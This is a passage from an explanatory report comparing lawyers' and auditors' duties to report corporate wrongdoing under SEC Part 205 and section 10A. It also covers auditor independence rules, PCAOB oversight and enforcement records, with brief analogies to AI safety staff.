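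The threshold rose again, and the lawyer had to reasonably conclude that there was "substantial evidence" of a violation that was continuing or about to occur, and that it was likely to cause substantial injury. An outside lawyer would then withdraw and tell the company in writing that professional considerations were the reason. An in-house lawyer would stop work on anything connected with the violation and tell the company that its response was inadequate. Neither had to contact the SEC, disown any document, or act on a violation that was over.

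Under the alternative, the company would have two business days to report the lawyer's notice, and the circumstances behind it, in a public filing. If it did not, the lawyer could inform the SEC. The alternative also handled dismissal better. A lawyer who reasonably believed the company had fired them for reporting would have to tell the chief legal officer, and the company would then have to disclose that notice too.

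Having the company disclose a lawyer's resignation would inform investors. A commenter, Jeffrey Schultz, had complained that the original plan "does little to warn investors about what is going on at the issuer". Company disclosure would also spare foreign lawyers from breaking confidentiality laws at home. But the SEC recognised that a company accused of wrongdoing was less likely to report itself than the departing lawyer was to report it. It also thought investors might take a resignation as proof of guilt before any proceedings had begun. The SEC asked whether a committee of independent directors should be able to keep the notice private if the committee decided, on legal advice, that the lawyer had acted unreasonably or that the company had since put things right.

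Public Citizen preferred the original proposal. It argued that if a lawyer's notice did damage the relationship with the client, having the client send the notice instead would fix the damage only formally. The alternative also depended on honest disclosure by a company that had just refused to correct a violation.

| | November 2002 proposal | January 2003 alternative | Part 205 as adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
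| Outside lawyer | Must withdraw, notify the SEC within one business day and disown tainted filings | Must withdraw and tell the company why in writing | Must explain to the company why its response is inadequate |
| In-house lawyer | Must notify the SEC and disown tainted filings, but need not resign | Must stop work on the matter and tell the company in writing | Same as an outside lawyer |
| Company | Must tell replacement lawyers | Must also disclose the lawyer's notice publicly within two business days | No duty to disclose |
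| Violation that is over | The lawyer may take the same steps | No step required | The lawyer may tell the SEC in some cases |
| Dismissed lawyer | May notify the SEC | Must tell the chief legal officer, and the company must disclose it | May tell the board |

Neither proposal became law. The SEC said that if it adopted either version, it would renumber paragraph (d) of section 205.3, on confidential information, and that paragraph is still (d). As the SEC stated in 2003, the rule it did adopt does not require a lawyer or a company to report evidence of a violation outside the company, and this is still the case.

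### What lawyers may disclose now

Paragraph (d) gives lawyers permission to reveal a company's confidential information to the SEC, without its consent, in three situations:

1. To prevent a material violation that is likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or investors.
2. To prevent the company from committing perjury or deceiving the SEC in an investigation or administrative proceeding.
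3. To repair the consequences of a material violation that has caused or may cause such injury, if the company used the lawyer's services to commit it.

The lawyer may reveal only as much as they reasonably believe necessary. Unlike a noisy withdrawal, this kind of disclosure can include the facts. When the SEC first proposed the permission, it said it had not made disclosure compulsory because the duty to make a noisy withdrawal would probably protect investors well enough. The agency then adopted the permission without that duty.

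The SEC said in 2002 that its permission to disclose would override a state rule forbidding the same disclosure, and that lawyers would still have to disclose where their state required it. At the time, it listed New Jersey, Wisconsin and Florida as states that required lawyers to disclose some client crimes or frauds.

According to *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023), Model Rule 1.13(c) separately permits a lawyer to reveal information if two conditions hold. The organisation's highest authority must have insisted on, or failed to deal properly with, something that is "clearly a violation of law", and the lawyer must reasonably believe that the violation is reasonably certain to cause the organisation substantial injury. The lawyer may then disclose what is needed to prevent that injury, even if Rule 1.6 would otherwise forbid it. This permission does not extend to lawyers whom the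 organisation hired to investigate an alleged violation, or to defend it or its staff.

Nebraska has adopted the same wording, according to the Nebraska Judicial Branch, but other jurisdictions have changed it in both directions:

- The D.C. Bar explains that the District of Columbia gives a company's secrets the same protection as an individual's, so its Rule 1.13 adds no extra permission to disclose.
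- In North Carolina, according to the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client*, a lawyer may disclose only what Rule 1.6 already allows, and may resign.
- Vermont is stricter on lawyers. Under *Vt. R. Prof. Cond. 1.13*, a lawyer "must reveal" the information where the expected harm is of a kind that the state's confidentiality rule already requires lawyers to disclose.

Model Rule 1.6 protects client confidences but lets lawyers disclose them in some cases to protect outsiders. As Daly described the rule in 2000, it let lawyers reveal a future crime only to prevent imminent death or substantial bodily harm. The ABA widened it in August 2003, two years after rejecting a similar change. If a client uses a lawyer's services to commit a crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause others substantial financial injury, the lawyer may now disclose information to prevent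 it or repair the damage. A lawyer may also disclose what is necessary to prevent reasonably certain death or serious bodily harm, even if no one is committing a crime. This last permission is closest to the dangers that AI safety staff test for.

The Illinois State Bar Association advises that a lawyer who knows of a client's fraud may tell third parties to prevent, lessen or rectify it. A lawyer who chooses not to tell anyone will probably still have to withdraw. In most places, then, a lawyer may be required to stop helping the client but is only permitted to warn others.

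The earlier side letter example shows how much this leaves to the lawyer. Suppose the audit committee also accepts the head of sales's denial, and the company includes the doubtful $12 million in its annual report. Under the November 2002 proposal, the in-house lawyer would have had to notify the SEC within one business day if she believed the figures were false and had helped prepare them. Under the January 2003 version, she would have stopped work on the matter and written to the company, which would have had to disclose her letter. Today she must tell the directors why she finds their answer inadequate, and she may then go to the SEC or do nothing more. Model Rule 1.13(c) might not even permit her to go to the SEC, because the company denies that the side letter ever took effect and so the conduct may not be "clearly" a violation.

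### Would clients stop confiding in their lawyers?

The opponents' main argument has four premises:

1. Managers tell lawyers about doubtful matters because they trust them not to tell outsiders.
2. A duty to notify the SEC would reduce that trust by much more than the existing permissions had.
3. Managers who trusted their lawyers less would keep information from them.
4. The violations that lawyers then failed to prevent would do more harm than the noisy withdrawals prevented.

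The ABA told the SEC that the proposal risked "creating divided loyalties and driving a wedge into the attorney-client relationship". The Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society predicted that clients would shut lawyers out of meetings where they might learn of a violation.

Public Citizen disputed the first premise. It argued that companies hire good securities lawyers because securities law is too complicated to manage without them, and that a lawyer who lacks the facts cannot do the work. That is a good reason to expect companies to keep hiring lawyers, but a weaker reason to expect each manager to be candid with them. A manager can give the lawyer everything needed for the annual report and still withhold an awkward email.

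Both sides had some evidence on the second premise. Public Citizen pointed out that most states already let lawyers disown false documents, that Texas and Virginia let them reveal much more, and that nothing indicated irreparable harm to lawyers and clients there. But the permission may have done little harm because lawyers so rarely used it, as Daly found in New York. Public Citizen itself argued that a duty would produce many more disclosures than a permission. If so, clients would also have more reason to worry about a duty.

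Patent law is a closer comparison. Public Citizen noted that lawyers practising before the US Patent and Trademark Office had to reveal a client's fraud on that office, even if the information was confidential, and could lose the right to practise there if they did not. Inventors evidently still hired patent lawyers, though it is harder to know how much they held back from them.

The third premise was a prediction, though a plausible one. Public Citizen replied that the worst offenders already hide things from honest lawyers. The managers whose behaviour might change are those who are unsure whether a plan is legal, and they are also the ones a lawyer can help most.

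The fourth premise depends on how often boards ignore their lawyers, as some invented numbers show. Suppose managers bring lawyers 100 equally serious problems, companies fix 90 after an internal report, and the threat of noisy withdrawal would get them to fix 8 more. The rule then does good overall only if it makes managers hide fewer than about 8 of the 100. If companies instead fixed 50 without the rule and another 40 because of the threat, the rule would do good overall unless managers hid more than about 44. The SEC believed that companies resolved the vast majority of problems internally, which by this arithmetic favors the opponents. But the problems that boards ignore may also be the worst ones, in which case counting all problems equally understates the good the rule could do.

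### Would lawyers become informers?

The ABA complained that a lawyer who must alert the regulator would have divided loyalties, because the lawyer would be working partly for the regulator. This complaint does not depend on what clients would do. Supporters could answer that the client is the company and that a manager who persists in fraud is usually harming it. A noisy withdrawal also reveals no conversation between lawyer and client, and the SEC maintained that it did not breach attorney-client privilege.

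The answer is weaker than it looks, because the SEC expected each notice to lead to an immediate inquiry. A notice that reliably leads to an investigation has much the same effect as an accusation, whatever it leaves out. It may also be harder to rebut, since the company cannot easily show the lawyer was mistaken without revealing advice it wants to keep private.

Opponents also questioned the SEC's authority. Some said that section 307 covered only reports inside the company, and they could cite senators who had described the amendment that way. Public Citizen pointed out that the text tells the SEC to issue "rules" that include one on internal reporting. That wording supports Public Citizen, although it shows only that the SEC could require noisy withdrawal, not that it should. Lawyers abroad objected that obeying the SEC would make them break their own countries' laws. The January alternative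 answered most of that objection by having the company give the notice instead of the lawyer.

### Does an internal report need a threat behind it?

Supporters argued that internal reporting works only if there are consequences when directors ignore the reports. They reasoned that at the companies most likely to commit fraud, senior officers may be involved and the board may be passive or under their influence. Internal reporting alone would then be, in Public Citizen's words, "least effective in those instances where it is needed most". Enron supports this argument because its directors already knew of much that was wrong, but it is one extreme case.

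Supporters also argued that permission to disclose would not be enough, because lawyers are "unlikely to put themselves at cross purposes with clients" unless they have to. They had better evidence for this claim. Public Citizen observed that Texas rules would have let Enron's lawyers disclose a great deal and that apparently none did. New York's rule also had hardly any known uses. Some lawyers may have stayed silent because they knew too little, but a permission so rarely used is a poor safeguard for investors.

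The last step in the argument was that the threat of a noisy withdrawal would make directors take internal reports seriously, so lawyers would seldom have to make one. Public Citizen added that if internal reporting worked perfectly, none would ever be needed and the rule would do no harm. But the fear of a notice that makes directors act may also make managers less candid with lawyers, so the rule could discourage them from asking for advice even if nobody ever used it.

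Nobody could observe the deterrent effect in advance. The SEC's estimate of ten disclosures a year would fit equally well whether the threat of disclosure worked on almost every board or almost every board already listened to its lawyers.

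## How auditors report illegal acts and stay independent

Congress gave auditors a duty to report in December 1995, seven years before it gave one to lawyers. The duty is in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act and, unlike the lawyers' rule, its last step is a report to the regulator. If directors leave a serious illegal act uncorrected, the SEC should learn of it within two business days of the auditor's report to the board, even if the company does nothing. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act added independence rules to section 10A, because an auditor who hopes for more work from the client, or a job there, has reasons not to start the procedure.

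### The steps of section 10A

A lawyer's duty under Part 205 begins when the lawyer becomes aware of evidence, but an auditor has to look for it. Section 10A, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires every audit to include procedures that give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts with a direct and material effect on the figures in the accounts. Tax evasion has a direct effect because it changes the tax the company records. Illegal dumping in a river affects the accounts only indirectly, through fines or damages, so the auditor doesn't have to design the audit to find it but must respond if it comes to light.

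The response has five steps:

1. The audit firm learns that an illegal act "has or may have occurred". It must determine whether the act is likely to have happened and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines, penalties and damages.
2. As soon as practicable, the firm must inform the appropriate managers and make sure that the audit committee is adequately informed too. It may leave out an act that is clearly inconsequential.
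3. If the company does not deal with the matter, the firm must report directly to the full board, again as soon as practicable. It must first have concluded that the act has a material effect on the accounts, and that neither senior managers nor the board have brought about a timely and appropriate remedy. It must also expect this failure to justify resigning or departing from its standard report.
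4. The company must notify the SEC within one business day after the board receives the report, and must give the audit firm a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy does not arrive in time, the firm has one more business day to send the SEC its own report. It may resign as well, but it must send the report either way.

In the standard report, known as a clean opinion, an auditor tells investors that the accounts are fairly presented. Otherwise, the auditor might add a reservation, declare the accounts wrong or decline to give an opinion. A listed company practically needs a clean opinion, so the threat in step 3 gives directors a strong reason to act before the SEC becomes involved.

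An "illegal act" is a breach of any law or any regulation with the force of law. This covers more than the securities and fiduciary violations in Part 205. The first two steps apply whether or not the act affects the accounts, but the later steps apply only if the effect is material.

Section 10A resembles the sliding scale Richard Painter suggested for lawyers. The auditor must look into a possible illegal act and report a likely one inside the company. The SEC gets a notice only when the matter is serious and the directors have had a chance to fix it. Painter's scale depended mainly on how likely the violation was, while the later steps of section 10A depend more on how much the violation matters to the accounts and what the company has done about it.

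Section 10A binds the audit firm, whereas Part 205 binds individual lawyers. This makes it harder for a firm to excuse itself by arguing that each member of the team saw only part of the evidence. But section 10A gives a junior auditor no step to take if the partner ignores the evidence.

### The deadlines at an invented company

Tarrow is a fictional listed company that makes water pumps, and its financial year ends in December. During the audit, a team member finds a $6 million "consulting" payment to a company owned by the brother of a foreign official whose agency had just awarded Tarrow a $140 million contract.

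| Date in 2027 | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The team member finds the payment, and the audit firm begins to assess it | None stated |
| Thursday 4 February | The firm decides that the payment was probably a bribe and tells the chief financial officer | As soon as practicable |
| Friday 5 February | The lead partner briefs the audit committee | As soon as practicable |
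| Friday 26 February | Tarrow has still not investigated. The firm concludes that the effect is material and that it cannot issue a standard report | None stated, but the company's remedy must be "timely" |
| Monday 1 March | The firm delivers its report to the board | As soon as practicable |
| Tuesday 2 March | Tarrow must notify the SEC and give the firm a copy | One business day after the board receives the report |
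| Wednesday 3 March | If Tarrow missed its deadline, the firm must send the SEC its own report. In this example it also resigns | One business day after the company's failure |
| Tuesday 9 March | Tarrow must announce the resignation publicly on Form 8-K | Four business days after the resignation |

The one-day limits apply only to the last part of this sequence. Section 10A sets no fixed limit on the time between the discovery and the report to the board, which is four weeks here. A patient auditor and an evasive company could stretch that time to months, because the auditor has to judge when a remedy is no longer timely.

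If Tarrow had hired outside investigators in February, dismissed those responsible and accounted properly for the likely penalties, the auditor would probably not have had to report to the board or the SEC, even though the bribe was still a crime. Under both Section 10A and Part 205, a good enough response ends the duty to report further.

Auditors have to report harm to the public beyond the audit committee only if it materially affects the accounts. Suppose the auditor learned instead that Tarrow was illegally selling pumps that contaminated drinking water. The audit firm would have to tell managers and the audit committee. However many people had drunk the water, the firm would have to go further only if the likely fines, damages or lost sales were material to Tarrow's accounts.

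### What the SEC receives, and who is protected

Section 10A requires the company to notify the SEC but does not specify what the notice must contain. Under the SEC's Rule 10A-1, as published by FindLaw, the company must write to the SEC's Office of the Chief Accountant, identify itself and its auditor, and give the date it received the auditor's report. It must also attach either the report or a summary that describes the likely illegal act and its possible effect on the accounts. The company may include its own view of the matter.

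Unlike a lawyer making a noisy withdrawal, an auditor who reports to the SEC says what they think happened. The SEC treats the report as an investigative record and keeps it out of public view, so a mistaken report does less damage to the company than a public accusation would.

Section 10A also protects the audit firm from private lawsuits over any finding, conclusion or statement in its report to the SEC, whether or not the firm was right. Rule 10A-1 extends this protection to a copy of the report that the company sends to the SEC. The rule does not mention what the firm tells managers in the earlier steps. Daly's lawyer in the bank example had no comparable protection.

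The SEC can impose a civil penalty on an audit firm that wilfully fails to send it a required report, and on anyone else who caused the failure.

The SEC puts the number of these notices at fewer than ten a year (*Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change*, 2025).

### The fixed end point

The lawyers' procedure has no equivalent of steps 4 and 5. A lawyer who gets an inadequate answer from the directors may choose whether to tell the SEC, but an auditor in the same position must tell it. When the directors read the auditor's report, they know that keeping quiet will delay disclosure to the SEC by only one business day.

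The SEC's alternative proposal of January 2003 would have brought lawyers closer to this arrangement. Under both, the company gets the first chance to report itself, so its adviser becomes an informer only if the company refuses. But under the proposal, a lawyer whose client refused could choose whether to tell the SEC.

Opponents of noisy withdrawal argued that managers would stop confiding in their lawyers. The same argument applies to auditors, since managers have a reason to hide a bribe from someone who may have to report it. Companies have still hired auditors since 1995, because the law requires audited accounts. This shows that a duty to report to the regulator need not destroy a profession that companies are forced to use, though it doesn't show how much managers hide from their auditors.

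Auditors also depend less than lawyers on people confiding in them. They can examine invoices, bank records and contracts, and can refuse to give a clean opinion if the company withholds them. Lawyers often learn of a plan because somebody asks whether it is legal, and may never find out otherwise. Safety staff at an AI company fall between the two, since they can run their own tests on a model but may depend on colleagues to tell them how the company intends to use it.

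### When the auditor resigns or is replaced

Investors don't see section 10A reports, but they learn that an auditor has left. Rule 10A-1 makes clear that reporting to the SEC does not excuse a company from announcing a change of auditor on Form 8-K, which companies use to disclose important events between regular reports. Companies have long had four business days to file the form.

When an auditor leaves, Item 304 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires the company to disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. The company must also disclose certain disagreements over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit, and certain warnings from the auditor, such as that it could no longer rely on what managers told it. The company must then ask the former auditor to write a letter to the SEC stating whether it agrees with this account, and must file the letter publicly.

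The letter makes it harder for the company to give a misleading explanation. If Tarrow announced on 9 March that it had parted with its auditor without disagreement, the auditor could publicly contradict it a few days later. Lawyers have no equivalent, so if Tarrow's general counsel resigned over the same bribe, the company would not have to publish the counsel's reasons.

There is still a gap, because the duty to report to the SEC begins only after the audit firm has reached the three conclusions in step 3. A firm that suspects a bribe could resign in early February, before it has decided whether the effect is material or whether the company's response is adequate. Investors would learn of the resignation, but Item 304 would not require anyone to explain it if there had been no disagreement or warning of the listed kinds. The next auditor would have to ask the former one what happened, and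 might not get a useful answer.

### Why auditors must be independent

Under Section 10A, the audit firm decides whether an act is probably illegal, whether it is material and whether the company has failed to fix it. A firm that wants to keep the client can decide any of these questions in the client's favour. The independence rules are meant to remove its reasons for doing so.

In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court described the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes loyalty to investors and creditors. An audit firm wanted to keep its working papers on a client's taxes from the tax authorities. Lawyers can often protect such papers because they act for the client, but the court refused to give auditors a similar protection because they are supposed to serve the public.

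The SEC's main independence rule is Rule 2-01, which Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* reproduces. The rule's general standard requires an auditor to be capable of objective and impartial judgement on every issue in the audit. Even an auditor who is capable of this breaks the rule if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude otherwise.

The SEC first asks whether a relationship or service does any of four things:

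- It gives the auditor an interest in common with the client, or one that conflicts with the client's.
- It makes the auditor check the auditor's own work.
- It makes the auditor act as the client's manager or employee.
- It makes the auditor an advocate for the client.

No employee could audit their employer under this standard, which is an obvious obstacle to applying it to AI safety staff.

### Investments, jobs and other work

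An auditor who owns shares in a client can lose money when the audit uncovers bad news. Rule 2-01 therefore bars the audit firm, the people who work on the audit and those who supervise them from directly owning any shares in the client. The ban also covers their spouses and dependents, and every partner in the office where the lead partner mainly works. Anyone under the ban who inherits shares in the client has 30 days to sell them after learning of them and gaining the right to sell.

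The rule also generally bars a bank's auditor from keeping more money at the bank than deposit insurance covers, or owing it more than $10,000 on a credit card. Otherwise an auditor deciding whether to warn the public about the bank might be worrying about their own savings.

Strict rules like these can catch harmless cases. When the SEC amended Rule 2-01 in 2020, it gave the example of an audit partner in Atlanta who was still repaying student loans from before her career began. The rule covers partners who work in the same office as the lead partner, so her loans could threaten the firm's independence from the lender even if she never worked on the lender's audit. The amended rule exempts student loans that a person took out before becoming covered by the restrictions.

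TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) criticizes the amendments for a different reason. It accepts that some of the old rules were outdated, but argues that the SEC ignored extensive evidence that audit firms were not complying with the existing rules. Both the SEC and its critic could be right, because the SEC could relax the rule on student loans while enforcing the other rules more firmly.

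Employment ties can also compromise an auditor's independence. A partner or professional employee of the audit firm may not work for the client or sit on its board. A close relative of someone on the audit may not hold a job with influence over the client's accounts. People who move from the client to the audit firm must stay out of any audit that covers time they worked for the client.

Other services were a much larger source of money. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Even if the audit itself was sound, a partner who upset Enron's managers put more than the audit fee at risk. Section 10A now bars audit firms from selling their audit clients several kinds of service:

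- Bookkeeping, designing financial systems, valuations, actuarial work and internal auditing. The firm would later be auditing figures or systems that it had produced.
- Management and human resources work, such as finding candidates for executive jobs. The firm would be making the company's decisions.
- Investment banking, legal services and expert testimony. The firm would be promoting the client or arguing its case.

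Audit firms may still sell tax advice and some other services, but the client's audit committee must approve them in advance and the company must disclose the approval to investors. Services that the company did not at first recognise as non-audit work are exempt from advance approval if they total no more than 5% of what it paid the auditor that year. The committee must still approve these before the audit ends.

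Rule 2-01 also restricts how auditors are paid. A firm may not charge a client a fee that depends on a particular result. An audit partner may not earn a bonus for selling the client anything other than audit work, because a partner who is trying to sell to a client has a reason to avoid disputes with that client.

### Familiarity and the next job

Audit partners who work with the same managers for years may come to trust them too much, so the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave a client after five consecutive years and stay away for five. Other important partners on the audit may stay for seven years and must then leave for two. A new partner also has less to lose by finding an old mistake, because someone else approved it.

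Some reformers wanted companies to change the whole audit firm, not just the audit partner. Richard Hatfield of the University of Alabama and two colleagues compared the two approaches. In Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011), he reported that auditors and clients grew more familiar over time, but that changing firms had no significant benefit over changing partners and "may be overkill". The United States still requires only partner rotation, while the European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions.

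The hope of a job with a client can also influence auditors. Section 10A bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive, finance chief or another senior accounting officer worked on its audit for the firm during the year before the new audit began. A partner who expects to become the client's finance chief may not want to challenge the people who will appoint them. After moving to the client, the former partner knows how the audit team works and may still have friends on it.

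The SEC applied this cooling-off period to anyone in a role overseeing financial reporting, including directors. In *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003), it exempted most people who had spent ten hours or less on the audit, since someone who counted stock for a day had probably not met the managers.

The waiting period depends on the audit cycle, so it can last much longer than a year. In the SEC's example, a company files its annual reports on 15 March 2003, 5 April 2004 and 10 March 2005. An auditor who last worked on the audit on 24 March 2003 could not take such a job before 11 March 2005, almost two years later. The penalty falls on the audit firm, which can no longer audit the company, so a company that hires a partner from the firm too soon must find a new auditor.

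### Who hires the auditor, and who may not lean on it

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, managers often chose the auditor who would check their accounts. The Act made the audit committee responsible for appointing the auditor, setting its pay, overseeing its work and settling disagreements between the auditor and management. The auditor reports directly to the committee. Committee members must be directors, and may not be affiliated with the company or take consulting or other fees from it beyond their pay as directors. Stock exchanges must refuse to list companies that do not comply.

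The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay them and the auditor whatever the committee decides is appropriate. The committee must also give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting or auditing. An employee who knows about a false invoice can then reach the directors who hired the auditor without going through a manager.

Managers can still pressure an auditor in many ways. Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley makes it unlawful for officers and directors, or people acting under their direction, to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor in order to make the accounts materially misleading. The SEC implemented this in Rule 13b2-2. Threatening to cancel the firm's other work, offering a partner a future job or giving the auditor a false legal analysis could all break the rule. Most of the independence rules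 restrict the auditor, but this one restricts managers. Part 205 has no similar ban to protect lawyers.

### The company still pays

Under all these rules, the company still pays for its own audit. The audit committee sets the fee, but the audit firm wants to keep the client.

The earlier calculation of the gatekeeper's incentive shows why this still matters. An auditor with a $1 million fee and a $100 million reputation did better to refuse a dishonest client once the chance of exposure was above 1%. But an auditor who refuses the client also loses its future fees. If the firm expected to keep the client for 20 years, it would lose about $20 million, and refusing would pay only if the chance of exposure was above 20%. (This ignores the fact that later fees are worth less today.)

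Partner rotation does not change this sum, because the firm keeps the client when a partner moves on. A ten-year limit on the firm would cut the loss to $10 million at most and the threshold to 10%. Hatfield's comments about familiarity do not rebut this argument for rotating firms. However, a firm near the end of its ten years may have little reason to put effort into understanding the client.

The audit committee reduces the problem more directly, if its members want a demanding auditor. A committee that wants to avoid conflict can choose an agreeable firm, as managers once did. The independence rules cannot prevent this, so someone outside the company has to check the audits.

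### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors after Enron collapsed. Before that, accountants had largely reviewed one another. The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Public companies and broker-dealers fund its work through fees, but a company that dislikes the results cannot choose a different inspector or withhold the fee, so companies pay for the oversight without controlling it.

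The PCAOB depends heavily on the SEC instead. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget and standards, as Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members* (2026) explains. Congress originally protected the members from removal without good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, and the SEC can now remove them at will. A commentator quoted in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* said that replacing the board has since become customary when political control of the SEC changes, which makes it harder to see its members as purely technical experts.

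The latest change to the PCAOB's board was unusually large. *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026) reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC appointed four new members and kept only George Botic from the old board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the largest audit firms. He and two other new members took office on 10 February (PCAOB, 2026). The fourth, Kyle Hauptman, joined in August, according to *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman* (Hagy, 2026). The SEC also cut the PCAOB's budget and its members' pay, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*.

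Audit firms had disliked the old board's tougher standards and record fines. Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB* describes the new direction as friendly to the industry. It notes that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, also came from Ernst & Young and has suggested that the PCAOB should be more responsive to the firms it oversees. A regulator needs people who understand how audits go wrong, as former auditors do. But drawing regulators from the firms they oversee creates the same familiarity problem, and no cooling-off rule like the one for a client's finance chief removes it.

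Inspections are changing too. On 2 November 2026 the SEC approved changes to the standard that requires audit firms to maintain quality control procedures and report on them to the PCAOB each year. According to Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*, Logothetis plans to build inspections around these procedures and examine fewer individual audit files. *AIA Conversation with SEC Leaders*, from the audit industry's own Center for Audit Quality, reports that Hohl has acknowledged this approach could be tougher on firms. Inspectors could find a weakness that affects hundreds of audits at once. But if an auditor found a suspicious payment and talked themselves out of reporting it, the evidence would be in an individual file, where an inspector who looks mainly at procedures is less likely to see it.

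Some changes more clearly reduce the PCAOB's role. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks. Auditors are supposed to work for investors. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reported that in May, Hohl argued that the PCAOB did not need its own independence rules because the SEC is responsible for them. Some of the PCAOB's rules are temporary ones from more than 20 years ago that conflict with newer SEC rules, so removing those would simplify the law without necessarily weakening it.

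The SEC is also reviewing its independence rules. Private equity firms are buying into accounting firms, and these new owners may have interests in the companies being audited. SEC Chief Accountant Hohl has denied that the review is meant to weaken the rules and said in December 2025 that there were no immediate plans for new ones, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*. The first step is to update the SEC staff's published answers to common questions.

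The PCAOB has kept its disciplinary powers through all this. On 30 September 2026 a federal court in Washington ruled in its favour in a case that arose from its proceedings against two anonymous auditors (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In November it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). It is not yet clear how readily the board, which has a smaller budget and is led by a former audit partner, will use those units against the large firms.

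## How the duties have been enforced and what they have achieved

The SEC can punish lawyers and auditors who fail to report. It has sometimes punished auditors for this, but apparently never a lawyer. Most reports under either duty stay confidential, so the evidence of what the duties have achieved comes from a few counts, court cases and studies.

### No cases against lawyers

Under Part 205, the SEC can treat a lawyer's failure to report as a breach of the securities laws and ask a court for civil penalties. It can also censure the lawyer, or temporarily or permanently ban them from practising before it, whether or not a state bar acts. Investors who lost money because a company's lawyer kept quiet cannot sue over a breach of Part 205, though they may have other claims.

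By March 2022, more than eighteen years after the rule took effect, the SEC had brought no cases under it. Lee (2022), then an SEC commissioner, acknowledged this in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance* and told an audience of securities lawyers that an unenforced rule "may fairly be said to be no rule at all". The SEC seems to have brought no cases under it since.

The SEC had opportunities to enforce the reporting rule against lawyers. In the mid-2000s it emerged that many companies had backdated executives' share options to days when the share price was lower, which made the options more valuable. The SEC sued the former general counsels of Apple, McAfee, Monster Worldwide and Comverse, alleging that they had altered or fabricated company records. It accused them of taking part in the schemes rather than failing to report them. The law professor John Coffee wrote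 in 2012 that lawyers had clearly known of misconduct in many such cases and that the SEC appeared never to have charged a lawyer under the reporting rule.

An older rule, Rule 102(e), also lets the agency ban professionals for improper conduct. According to Lee, the agency has generally used it against lawyers only as an extra penalty once they have been found to have broken securities law. It had settled on much the same policy by 1988.

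Lack of will may not be the only reason for the SEC's restraint. Halper, Hogan and Magid defended that restraint in a 2022 memo for the law firm Cadwalader, *“Minimum Standards” for Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC*. They doubted that the agency could judge a lawyer's advice without seeing privileged communications, which a client can usually withhold. The SEC would face the same difficulty in a case about what a lawyer knew and failed to report, and the double negative in the reporting trigger would make such a case even harder to prove.

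Lee wanted the SEC to write further standards, including duties to investigate warning signs and to keep records that support legal advice. Halper and colleagues questioned whether the SEC still could, because the 180 days that section 307 gave it to issue rules ended in January 2003.

There is also little evidence that lawyers obey the rule. Lee said in a footnote that she knew anecdotally of lawyers who had reported up the ladder and that this had sometimes led to internal investigations, but she didn't say how many.

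The SEC publishes one set of figures, on the rule's paperwork. In February 2025 it sought to reinstate, without change, the approval that federal agencies need for rules that impose paperwork. According to PolicyRisk's *SEC Renews Lawyer Violation Reporting Mandate* (2025), the SEC estimated that the rule covered 11,484 issuers and that about 346 of them, or 3%, had set up or would set up a qualified legal compliance committee. It estimated that each of these would spend two hours a year on the committee's written procedures, for a total of 692 hours and $242,200 in outside lawyers' fees.

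These figures measure the paperwork for the optional committees, so they don't show how many lawyers reported anything. They do suggest that the legal scholars who expected many companies to adopt such committees were wrong, since nearly all companies have left their lawyers with the longer procedure.

### The auditors' reports, and some that were missing

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, has counted the reports the SEC received under section 10A. *Review of Reporting Under Section 10A* (2000) counted six in the almost four years to mid-December 1999. *Securities Exchange Act* (2003) added 23 up to May 2003, for a total of 29. The annual rate had risen from under two to nearly seven. The SEC's recent estimate of fewer than ten a year suggests that the rate has not changed much since. For comparison, companies filed about 2,800 notices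 of a change of auditor in the 2002 financial year.

When auditors did report, they had often found something serious. SEC officials told GAO that they investigated every report. Of the 29 companies, ten were still under investigation in 2003 and eight had faced SEC action, over matters such as fraudulently valued assets and understated expenses. The SEC had closed the other eleven without formal action, sometimes because the company had gone out of business, was very small, or had fixed its problems after talking to the agency.

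By the same date the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, the first in October 2000. In some of these it also accused the auditor of other failings, such as falsely certifying the accounts. Six had settled and the seventh was still in court. In five of the settlements the auditors accepted suspensions of between one and ten years from practising before the SEC, and in the sixth they paid money penalties.

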